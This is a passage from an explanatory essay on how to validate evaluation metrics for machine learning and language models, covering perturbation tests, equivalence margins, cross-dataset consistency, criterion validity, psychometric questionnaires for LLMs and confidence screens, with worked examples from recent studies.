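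The formula for CKA explains the failure. If λ is the size of a component (its singular value), the similarity between the original and the damaged version is

CKA = √(Σ λ⁴ over the components kept / Σ λ⁴ over all components)

Suppose a representation has one component of size 10 and a hundred of size 1. Variance is proportional to the square of size, so the hundred small components hold half of the variance. If all of them are deleted, the CKA between the original and the reduced representation is still √(10,000/10,100) = 0.995, where 1 means identical. The orthogonal Procrustes measure rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and calculates the remaining distance, which here would be 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2.

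PWCCA was the most sensitive of the three measures but failed the specificity test. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA did much better. A researcher who checked only for stability across starting weights would have chosen CKA, the least sensitive of the three.

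### Damaged and reworded text

For text, researchers now usually ask a language model to write the altered versions. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan and colleagues had a model propose one to three general ways to make outputs worse on a chosen dimension, such as helpfulness, and then apply each one subtly or obviously. For the neutral versions, the model rephrased sentences, reordered them, replaced words with synonyms or changed the style.

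Their separate scores for sensitivity and stability are hard to compare. Random scores always get a sensitivity of 0.5, but their stability depends on how spread out they are, because stability is one minus the average change in score. Scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, which gives a stability of 0.67. Rescaling the same scores to between 0.80 and 0.90 would raise stability to 0.97 and leave sensitivity at 0.5. Ryan and colleagues normalise the scores first and compare the results with a random baseline, and a stability figure means little without both steps.

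*ReEvalMed* applies the two tests to metrics that compare a computer-written X-ray report with a correct one. A language model rewrote real reports, changing one aspect at a time, and clinicians checked all 400 resulting pairs. A dangerous change might turn a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm mass, while a harmless one might call the mass a lesion. The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the nine metrics.

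| Metric | What it compares | Dangerous changes | Harmless changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Word vectors | 97.3 | 93.0 | −4.3 |
| BLEU | Runs of matching words | 78.5 | 41.9 | −36.6 |
| RadGraph | Findings and how they relate | 81.4 | 58.6 | −22.8 |
| GREEN | Errors found by a language model | 74.3 | 74.8 | +0.5 |
| CheXbert | Labels for 14 conditions | 87.7 | 90.4 | +2.7 |

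A good metric would score reports with harmless changes well above dangerous ones. Seven of the nine metrics scored the dangerous reports higher on average. BERTScore gave the highest scores to reports with harmless changes, so it would have seemed the most robust on that test alone.

The study's design partly explains the negative differences. The researchers kept most of the surrounding report in the dangerous pairs, but often cut the harmless pairs down to the altered phrase so that a metric couldn't score well just because the rest of the report matched. As a result, a harmless change usually altered a much larger share of the text. BLEU averaged 0 on one group of harmless changes, which included replacing "Severe cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) with "Moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly". BLEU normally counts matching runs of one to four words, and a two-word phrase contains no runs of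 three or four.

A smaller test in *ReEvalMed* had the same problem. The researchers rewrote four reports at five levels of severity, from style changes to contradictions, such as a report that says a catheter has been removed and later describes it as badly placed. Scores should have fallen at every level, but all the metrics scored reports with one dangerous error above reports with trivial errors, and contradictory reports above reports with several dangerous errors. The researchers point out that the trivial errors involved more rewriting than the single dangerous one, and that a contradiction needs only a short insertion.

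These results show that most of the metrics respond more to the amount of changed text than to its medical importance. They don't show how the metrics would rank two changes of equal size. The researchers could test this by making each change in a separate copy of the same full report, for example by replacing "3 cm" with "8 cm" in one copy and "mass" with "lesion" in the other.

### Showing that a rewording made no difference

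To show that a rewording left the score unchanged, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin δ, the largest average change they would consider negligible, and run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an average change of −δ or lower and the other to rule out an average change of +δ or higher. If both succeed, the average change is smaller than the margin.

Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging a Review by its Cover*, tested 29 metrics that use a language model to grade peer reviews on properties such as depth and constructiveness. They compared the scores of 674 reviews from two machine learning conferences with those of 4,044 rewrites meant to change the wording but keep every judgment and argument. They used both an ordinary test for a difference and an equivalence test. The scores of 23 metrics changed significantly, and the other six passed the equivalence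 test. With a second language model as the grader, 24 of the 29 metrics were classified the same way.

The equivalence results depend heavily on the margin. Amirshahi and colleagues set it at 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences, which are the changes in score from each original review to its rewrite. The margin therefore grows with the metric's own noise, as two invented metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 illustrate.

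| | Noisy metric | Precise metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average change after rewording | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of the changes | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Margin (0.2 standard deviations) | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Average change within the margin | Yes | No |

The noisy metric shifts five times as much as the precise one and passes, given enough pairs. More pairs would not make the precise metric pass, because its average change is outside its margin. Its developers could make it pass by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each change, even though this would make the metric worse. The total standard deviation would rise to 0.104 and the margin to 0.021, so its shift of 0.01 would count as negligible.

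This happened with two of the real metrics. A score for how much criticism a review contains, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.017 on average and passed because its margin was 0.033. A relevance score, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by 0.012 and failed because its margin was also 0.012. As a share of its scale, the metric that passed shifted about seven times as much as the one that failed.

Amirshahi and colleagues chose this margin because 0.2 is the conventional threshold for a small effect and because it allows comparisons between metrics with different scales. They warn that their classifications depend on it. But the convention comes from Cohen's d, which usually divides by the spread of scores between individuals, and the spread of the changes can be much smaller or larger. A margin based on how much scores differ between reviews would also work on any scale, and wouldn't favor a metric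 whose scores for the same review vary at random.

Measuring how much a metric's score drops when reviews are deliberately made worse would give a still better margin. Suppose deleting a review's main objection lowers the score by 0.30 on average. A shift of 0.01 after rewording is then about 3% of that drop. If the same deletion lowers another metric's score by only 0.02, a shift of 0.01 is half of the drop and hardly negligible.

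The peer-review study didn't include any damaged reviews, so its six "robust" metrics are, in the terms used here, only stable. With 800 independent pairs, random scores would pass the same equivalence test about 99% of the time, even at the study's strict significance level, because their average change would be close to zero and their margin wide. The six metrics are probably better than random scores. Several count or check for specific things, such as suggestions the author could act on, which Amirshahi and colleagues reasonably suggest survive rewording. Removing those suggestions from some reviews would show whether the scores fall.

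### Consistency in the response to damage

A metric meant to work across domains should respond similarly to the same damage in each one. People often require similar scores instead, but scores should differ when the datasets differ in quality. If removing a key fact lowers the average score from 0.85 to 0.65 on news and from 0.65 to 0.45 on law, the metric is consistent even though its levels differ. A metric that stays between 0.84 and 0.85 on both, with or without the key fact, has steadier scores but is useless for detecting the loss.

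Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, define consistency in this way for metrics that judge image generators. Most of these metrics calculate a distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones. For each dataset k, the researchers apply a degradation τ, such as blur, at severity s, and measure the distance Δₖ(τ, s) between the degraded images and the originals. They then compare the responses on two datasets, j and k:

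L = log₂[Δⱼ(τ, s) / Δₖ(τ, s)]

Their consistency score, Λ, is the average absolute value of L over all degradations, severities and pairs of datasets. It is 0 if the metric always responds equally across datasets, and 1 if the responses typically differ by a factor of two.

They used six datasets, including everyday photographs, faces, chest X-rays and satellite images. They randomly split each dataset into two parts 20 times and measured the distance between the parts, which should be close to zero. They counted a degradation as detected if its distance exceeded 95% of these baseline distances. The table shows six of the eight metrics. The coefficient of variation measures how much the baseline distance varied between splits.

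| Metric | Coefficient of variation | Degradations detected | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.002–0.012 | 66.7% | 1.78 |
| FID | 0.008–0.016 | 87.2% | 0.92 |
| FWD | 0.015–0.073 | 56.7% | 1.36 |
| APEX-CLIP | 0.036–0.055 | 96.7% | 0.87 |
| CMMD | 0.090–0.249 | 96.7% | 1.07 |
| KID | 2.9–375 | 89.4% | 0.97 |

LPIPS and FWD were among the steadiest metrics from split to split, but they detected the fewest degradations and responded least consistently across datasets. KID detected most of the degradations. Its coefficient of variation of up to 375 makes it look very unstable, but only because its average baseline distance is almost zero, as it should be.

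The detection rates are not entirely fair to LPIPS and FWD. LPIPS compares images in pairs, and two unrelated photographs differ more than a photograph and a slightly blurred copy of it. Its baseline is therefore very high, which probably hides mild degradations that LPIPS does register. FWD has a large upward bias in small samples, and the detection test used only 1,000 images, so FWD might do better with more images.

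Λ isn't sufficient by itself either. A metric that returned a distance of 5 for any two sets of images would have a perfect Λ of 0 but detect no differences. A metric's response to the same change should also sometimes differ between datasets. Changing the colours matters more for photographs of skin lesions, where colour can help a diagnosis, than for satellite images that only need to be sorted into cities and forests.

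Gallegati and colleagues also separate inconsistencies that are easy to correct from those that aren't. If a metric responds twice as strongly on faces as on satellite images to every kind of damage, L is always 1, and dividing the scores for faces by two solves the problem. If the response is four times as strong for blur but equal for noise, no single correction works. To tell these cases apart, they compute the variance of L for each pair of datasets. The metric DINO+MMD had the lowest average variance, 0.62, although its Λ of 1.16 was worse than most. APEX-CLIP had the best Λ but a variance of 1.50. So DINO+MMD might be more consistent than APEX-CLIP after an adjustment, even though APEX-CLIP is the most consistent without one.

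### Unrealistic damage and rewording that isn't neutral

Blur and random noise are convenient because researchers can apply them in exact amounts, but image generators make other mistakes, such as hands with six fingers. A metric can therefore be good at detecting artificial damage but poor at detecting real differences. Gallegati and colleagues found that FID's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.85 for degraded images but only 0.37 for images from real generators. DINO+MMD's correlation was slightly higher for real generators, at 0.71 compared with 0.65 for degraded images. The correlations for real generators are imprecise because they come from few groups of images, but relying on blur and noise to choose a metric could still lead to the wrong choice.

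Damage written by a language model looks more natural, but it is harder to know how much there is. Ryan et al. asked a colleague outside the project to rate 150 simplified sentences, of which 90 were damaged, 30 reworded and 30 unaltered. The colleague's ratings had a sensitivity of 0.83, so about one damaged sentence in six didn't get a lower rating than its original. On one dataset, the automatic metrics detected 97.8% of the damage. They may detect damage better than a person does, or they may detect phrasing that is typical of the model when it is asked to write badly. Copying the damage from mistakes in real outputs would avoid the second possibility.

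The colleague's ratings had a stability of 0.80, so the ratings of the reworded sentences changed by an average of 0.20 on the normalised scale. Ryan and colleagues take the two results as evidence that the alterations worked as intended. With only one rater, though, we cannot tell whether the rewording changed the quality of the sentences or the rater was inconsistent. Having the colleague rate some unaltered sentences twice would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

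Ding and colleagues found that changing a network's random seed, which sets things like its starting weights, can make an important difference, though they had counted it among their neutral changes. Among 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the seed used for their final stage of training, accuracy on one set of unusually tricky sentences ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. PWCCA, which had seemed too sensitive to random seeds, tracked these differences best, with a rank correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.46 for CKA. The researchers therefore replaced their pass-or-fail tests with correlations between a measure's distances and differences in performance.

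The same doubt applies to the reworded peer reviews. Graduate students compared 50 of them with the originals, and in 94% of their judgments, both versions would give the paper's author equivalent feedback. But two reviews can make the same points with different clarity, and clarity is arguably part of being constructive. If the rewrites were clearer, the score changes in some of the 23 metrics may have been correct.

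That can't account for all of the changes, because they went in opposite directions. A score for constructiveness rose by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 5, while a score for "constructive value" from another paper fell by 0.71 on a scale from 1 to 10. Unless the two scores measure quite different things, at least one of them changed for some reason other than quality. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the second score fell because it compares each review with one written by a person, so a rewrite may score lower just because it sounds less like the human version.

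## Whether the score tracks an outside criterion

Researchers can also check whether a metric predicts a separately measured outcome that people care about, known as a criterion. If a metric is meant to measure how helpful a chatbot's answers are, the criterion might be how few customers come back with the same question. Researchers collect both figures for many systems and correlate them. Unlike a known-group comparison, this doesn't require knowing in advance which systems are better.

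A metric that scores everything 0.85 can't correlate with anything, so a clear correlation rules out complete insensitivity. Whether the correlation also supports the intended meaning of the score depends largely on how independent the criterion is.

### Similar methods and different methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that reliability and validity both depend on agreement between measurements. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, such as the same questionnaire given twice, while validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Most comparisons fall in between. For instance, the two halves of a test contain different questions, so agreement between them is slightly closer to validity than agreement between two sittings of the same test.

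Every score reflects the method as well as the trait. Two similar methods share biases, so their scores agree even if neither measures the trait. Campbell and Fiske illustrated this with 1934 data from schoolchildren who judged one another's character and took a word-association test.

| Trait | Reliability of classmates' ratings | Reliability of word-association test | Correlation between the two |
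|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Poise | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| School drive | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The classmates' ratings were reliable but hardly agreed with the test. The test was noisy, but correcting for unreliability raises the correlations only to between 0.18 and 0.28. The ratings also barely distinguished one trait from another. Ratings of honesty correlated at 0.78 with ratings of school drive, nearly as high as the honesty ratings' own reliability (0.80). The children may mostly have been rating how much they liked each other.

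The low correlations don't show which method was at fault. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not one unified trait. The ratings might have been good and the word-association test useless, though the overlap between traits makes that less likely.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and moral values. They checked reliability by changing the prompt's final punctuation, rewording the questions and reversing the order of the answer options.

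Most models gave the same answer at least 75% of the time after the punctuation changed. Rewording changed more answers, but for most models no more than it did for 144 people who took both versions. Reversing the options changed many more. Changing the punctuation altered none of Gemma 3 1B's answers to the racism questions, but reversing the options altered all of them. The model was probably choosing by position, which the punctuation check could not reveal.

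Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people. Sexism and racism, for example, correlated at 0.47. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, this is fairly weak evidence of validity because both measures are questionnaires. A model trained to reject offensive statements would score low on both, however it behaved elsewhere.

Jung and colleagues therefore compared the scores with behaviour in more realistic tasks:

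- For sexism, each model wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph. The researchers counted words associated with gender stereotypes.
- For racism, each model recommended neighbourhoods to people who were moving house and differed only in their stated race. The researchers measured how much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white people were.
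- For moral values, each model gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who was performing badly. GPT-4o judged which value the advice supported, and matched human judgments 88% of the time.

The questionnaires did not predict behaviour. Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative. They were negative for sexism and racism, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters. Most of the models had passed the punctuation and rewording checks, so scores that stayed stable under those changes did not necessarily predict behaviour.

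With only sixteen models, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, so some of the questionnaires could have modest predictive value. The relationship is imperfect even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites a correlation of about 0.47 between behaviour and a questionnaire about specific intentions, and describes that as strong. It also notes that earlier studies gave models the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, which may have weakened the link.

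The published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Suppose two 300-word letters are identical except for the pronouns, and each has ten other communal words. If Kelly's letter contains "her" 12 times and Joseph's contains "his" nine times and "him" three times, the sexism score is about 1.15, where anything above 1 counts as stereotyped. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so pronouns may account for part of the apparent sexism and some of the differences between models.

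The housing task may partly measure knowledge. A model can't steer white people towards richer neighbourhoods unless it has some information about which are richer. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, showed almost no racial gap, perhaps because its choices were close to random. Larger models may have more knowledge of neighbourhoods and more training in rejecting racist statements, which would produce the negative correlation. The gap still matters to people looking for a home, and the questionnaire would mislead anyone who used it to predict the gap.

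### A criterion calculated from the same answers

If a model's confidence is higher when it is right, a company can use the model's confident answers and send the rest to a person. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested a way to identify models whose confidence is not useful for this. Twenty models answered 524 questions and, after each answer, chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it.

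The screen is based mainly on two rates:

L = share of wrong answers that the model keeps

F = share of right answers that the model withdraws

A model that keeps everything has an L of 1, and a model that withdraws everything has an F of 1. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) explains that both patterns are uninformative, because the response doesn't depend on the question. The screen's usual limits are 0.95 for L and 0.50 for F.

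The table shows how well confidence worked for selective answering. The second column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The third gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from keeping only the 70% of answers with the highest confidence.

| Screen result | Chance of the right order | Change in accuracy |
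|---|---|---|
| Valid (14 models) | 0.624 | +3.1 |
| Indeterminate (3 models) | 0.554 | +2.8 |
| Invalid (3 models) | 0.357 | −0.8 |

Two of the three invalid models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 80B Think, had confidence that was insensitive to correctness. Gemini kept 96.6% of its answers, and was right on 94.3% of those it kept and 94.4% of those it withdrew. Qwen kept 99%. DeepSeek-R1's confidence was backwards. It withdrew most of its answers, and 98.6% of those were right, compared with 25.3% of those it kept. Its chance of the right order was 0.031, so reversing the signal would give 0.969, much better than the best valid model's 0.717. Without DeepSeek-R1, the invalid group averages 0.520, about the same as guessing.

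The screen did predict poor selective answering, but mostly because the two are nearly the same calculation. If a model can only keep or withdraw an answer, the chance of the right order is exactly

1 − (L + F)/2

For DeepSeek-R1 this gives 0.066, close to the observed 0.031, which also used the bets. Cacioli acknowledges that the screen and the criterion are closely related, and as a partial remedy repeatedly applied the screen to half of the questions and measured selective answering on the other half. The valid models did better in all 1,000 splits, with a median effect size of 1.77. This shows that the quality of a model's confidence carries over to new questions of the same kind, which in Campbell and Fiske's terms is closer to reliability than to validity. A more independent criterion would be whether people make fewer mistakes when they use the model's confidence to decide which answers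 to check.

The classifications have also changed. In the corrected version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), released in November 2026, Cacioli explained that the tiers reported earlier had not come from the protocol as implemented. The corrected screen, applied to 452 two-choice questions, classifies only DeepSeek-R1 as invalid, four models as indeterminate and 15 as valid. Two of the indeterminate models kept 96% of their wrong answers but made too few mistakes for a firm classification. The earlier comparison between three invalid and 14 valid models is therefore provisional at best, and Cacioli calls the new results descriptive until someone tests them on new data.

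A related rule in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) rejects a signal if more than 95% of responses are in one category. This rule can mistake a good signal for an insensitive one. Suppose a model gets 970 of 1,000 questions right and is confident on exactly those 970. Its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but the rule would reject it because 97% of responses are in one category. The rule is safer for small models that make many mistakes.

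### Repeatable marks and correct marks

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three language models mark 996 students' short answers to science questions, three times each. They compared the marks, along with some simple text measures such as answer length, with official right-or-wrong labels that did not come from the models. The table's last column gives the chance that a random right answer scored above a random wrong one.

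| Marker | Reliability over three runs (ICC) | Same mark in two runs | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.977 | 36% | 0.909 |
| DeepSeek | 0.992 | 72% | 0.900 |
| Qianwen | 0.981 | 41% | 0.872 |
| Answer length | Repeats exactly | 100% | 0.585 |
| Word overlap with the correct answer | Repeats exactly | 100% | 0.741 |
| Combination of simple measures | Repeats exactly | 100% | 0.756 |

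Scoring answers by length is as repeatable as possible but almost the worst at identifying right answers. Among the language models, DeepSeek was the steadiest, but GPT agreed slightly better with the labels. Their difference of 0.009 is too small to mean much, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.013. The gap between the language models and the simple measures is far larger and is good evidence that the models responded to more than length and shared vocabulary.

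Accuracy alone is less impressive. When a mark of at least 3 out of 4 counted as right, GPT agreed with 84.5% of the labels, but a marker that marked every answer wrong would agree with 74.9%, since the error counts imply that only 250 of the 996 answers were officially right.

Agreement between the three models was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Their marks correlated at about 0.9 with one another, but all three disagreed with the official label on the same 89 answers. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect about four such cases. The models may tend to make the same mistakes, or some of the labels may be wrong or debatable. Separate ratings from teachers could have helped settle this, but Zhao and Li had none.

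### Separating ability from size

A metric can predict an outcome because both depend on something else. For language models, the obvious candidate is size. A model's parameter count is the same on every dataset, so it would be a perfectly stable metric. It would also predict many outcomes, because larger models tend to do better at most things.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate model size from ability using 4,395 models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. Size alone explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for only some of the agreement between them.

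Kearns's method treats each score as a combination of a few underlying capabilities plus error specific to the task:

score of model j on task i = Σₖ Lᵢₖ fₖⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here fₖⱼ is how much of capability k the model has, Lᵢₖ is how much the task depends on it, and eᵢⱼ is the error. The capabilities themselves depend partly on size:

fₖⱼ = wₖ log(sizeⱼ) + uₖⱼ

The term uₖⱼ is the part that size doesn't explain. Kearns first converts the scores to a log-odds scale and adjusts them for guessing. An older method, observational scaling laws, summarises the scores with principal components and doesn't account for error in individual tasks. Its estimate of a general capability may therefore include a quirk of one task, such as its answer format.

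To compare the methods, Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to fit how they depended on those capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the new method, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for model size alone. Both methods that used scores from other tasks beat size on all 19 tasks, so those scores contain information that size doesn't.

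The advantage of the new method over the older one is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the total improvement came from a single task about sequences of events. Without that task, the average error would be 0.89 for the new method and 0.99 for the older one.

Kearns also argues that accounting for size shows that the "general ability" found in earlier studies is illusory. In an ordinary analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, while the largest factor in the new model explained 41%. But the largest factor also explained 41% in a version that converted the scores to log-odds and left size out, so the drop seems to come from the conversion rather than the adjustment for size.

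The hidden tasks were not a very independent criterion either. All 19 were multiple-choice tasks from the same benchmark, so Campbell and Fiske would count agreement between them as closer to reliability than to validity. Predicting how well models do at open-ended work would be a stronger test of whether the capabilities are real.

### Noise and shared bias in the criterion

Noise in the criterion lowers its correlation with a metric, just as noise in the metric does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with people's ratings of their behaviour on five traits, and found an average correlation of 0.09. The ratings had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62, so even perfect self-descriptions could correlate with them at only about 0.55 to 0.78.

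The most reliable ratings were for guardedness, or how cautious a model is. They also agreed fairly well with ratings by a language model (0.63), but their correlation with self-described guardedness was −0.14. Noise in the ratings can't explain that result. It also can't explain why self-described verbosity barely predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12), since counting words involves no human judgment.

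A bias that the metric and the criterion share, such as a preference for long answers, can raise the correlation between them. So can information passing from one measure to the other. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, staff and teammates rated the assertiveness of 124 trainee psychologists, who also rated themselves. The teammates' ratings correlated 0.71 with the staff's but only 0.46 with the trainees' own. The staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making theirs, but they also had plenty of other evidence, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement was independent.

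### When the systems are too alike

A good metric can have a low correlation with a good criterion if the systems hardly differ. Campbell and Fiske warned about this problem, known as restriction of range. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.8 with user success across all language models. It then explains 0.64 of the variance in success, and other things explain 0.36. If we test only models whose scores have half the usual standard deviation, the explained part falls to a quarter of its size, or 0.16, while the other part stays at 0.36. The correlation is now √(0.16/0.52) = 0.55. In general, if the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to a fraction u of its original value, the correlation r becomes

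r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

| Spread of scores compared with all models | Correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 23 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 76 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 450 |

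The metric is equally good in every row. A study of ten leading models could easily find no correlation and wrongly conclude that the metric is insensitive.

Cacioli's data may contain a real example. Among the 14 valid models, the correlation between confidence and correctness did not predict how well selective answering worked (rank correlation 0.07). For the same models, the rank correlation was 0.76 when Cacioli calculated both figures separately for each question type. Results varied much more between question types than between the models' overall averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, had a 0.965 chance of the right order on one type and 0.485 on another.

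Adding much weaker models would widen the range but could make the test too easy, as with known groups that differ too much. Across models from one billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, size alone would probably correlate fairly well with user success. Testing more models of similar quality avoids this problem.
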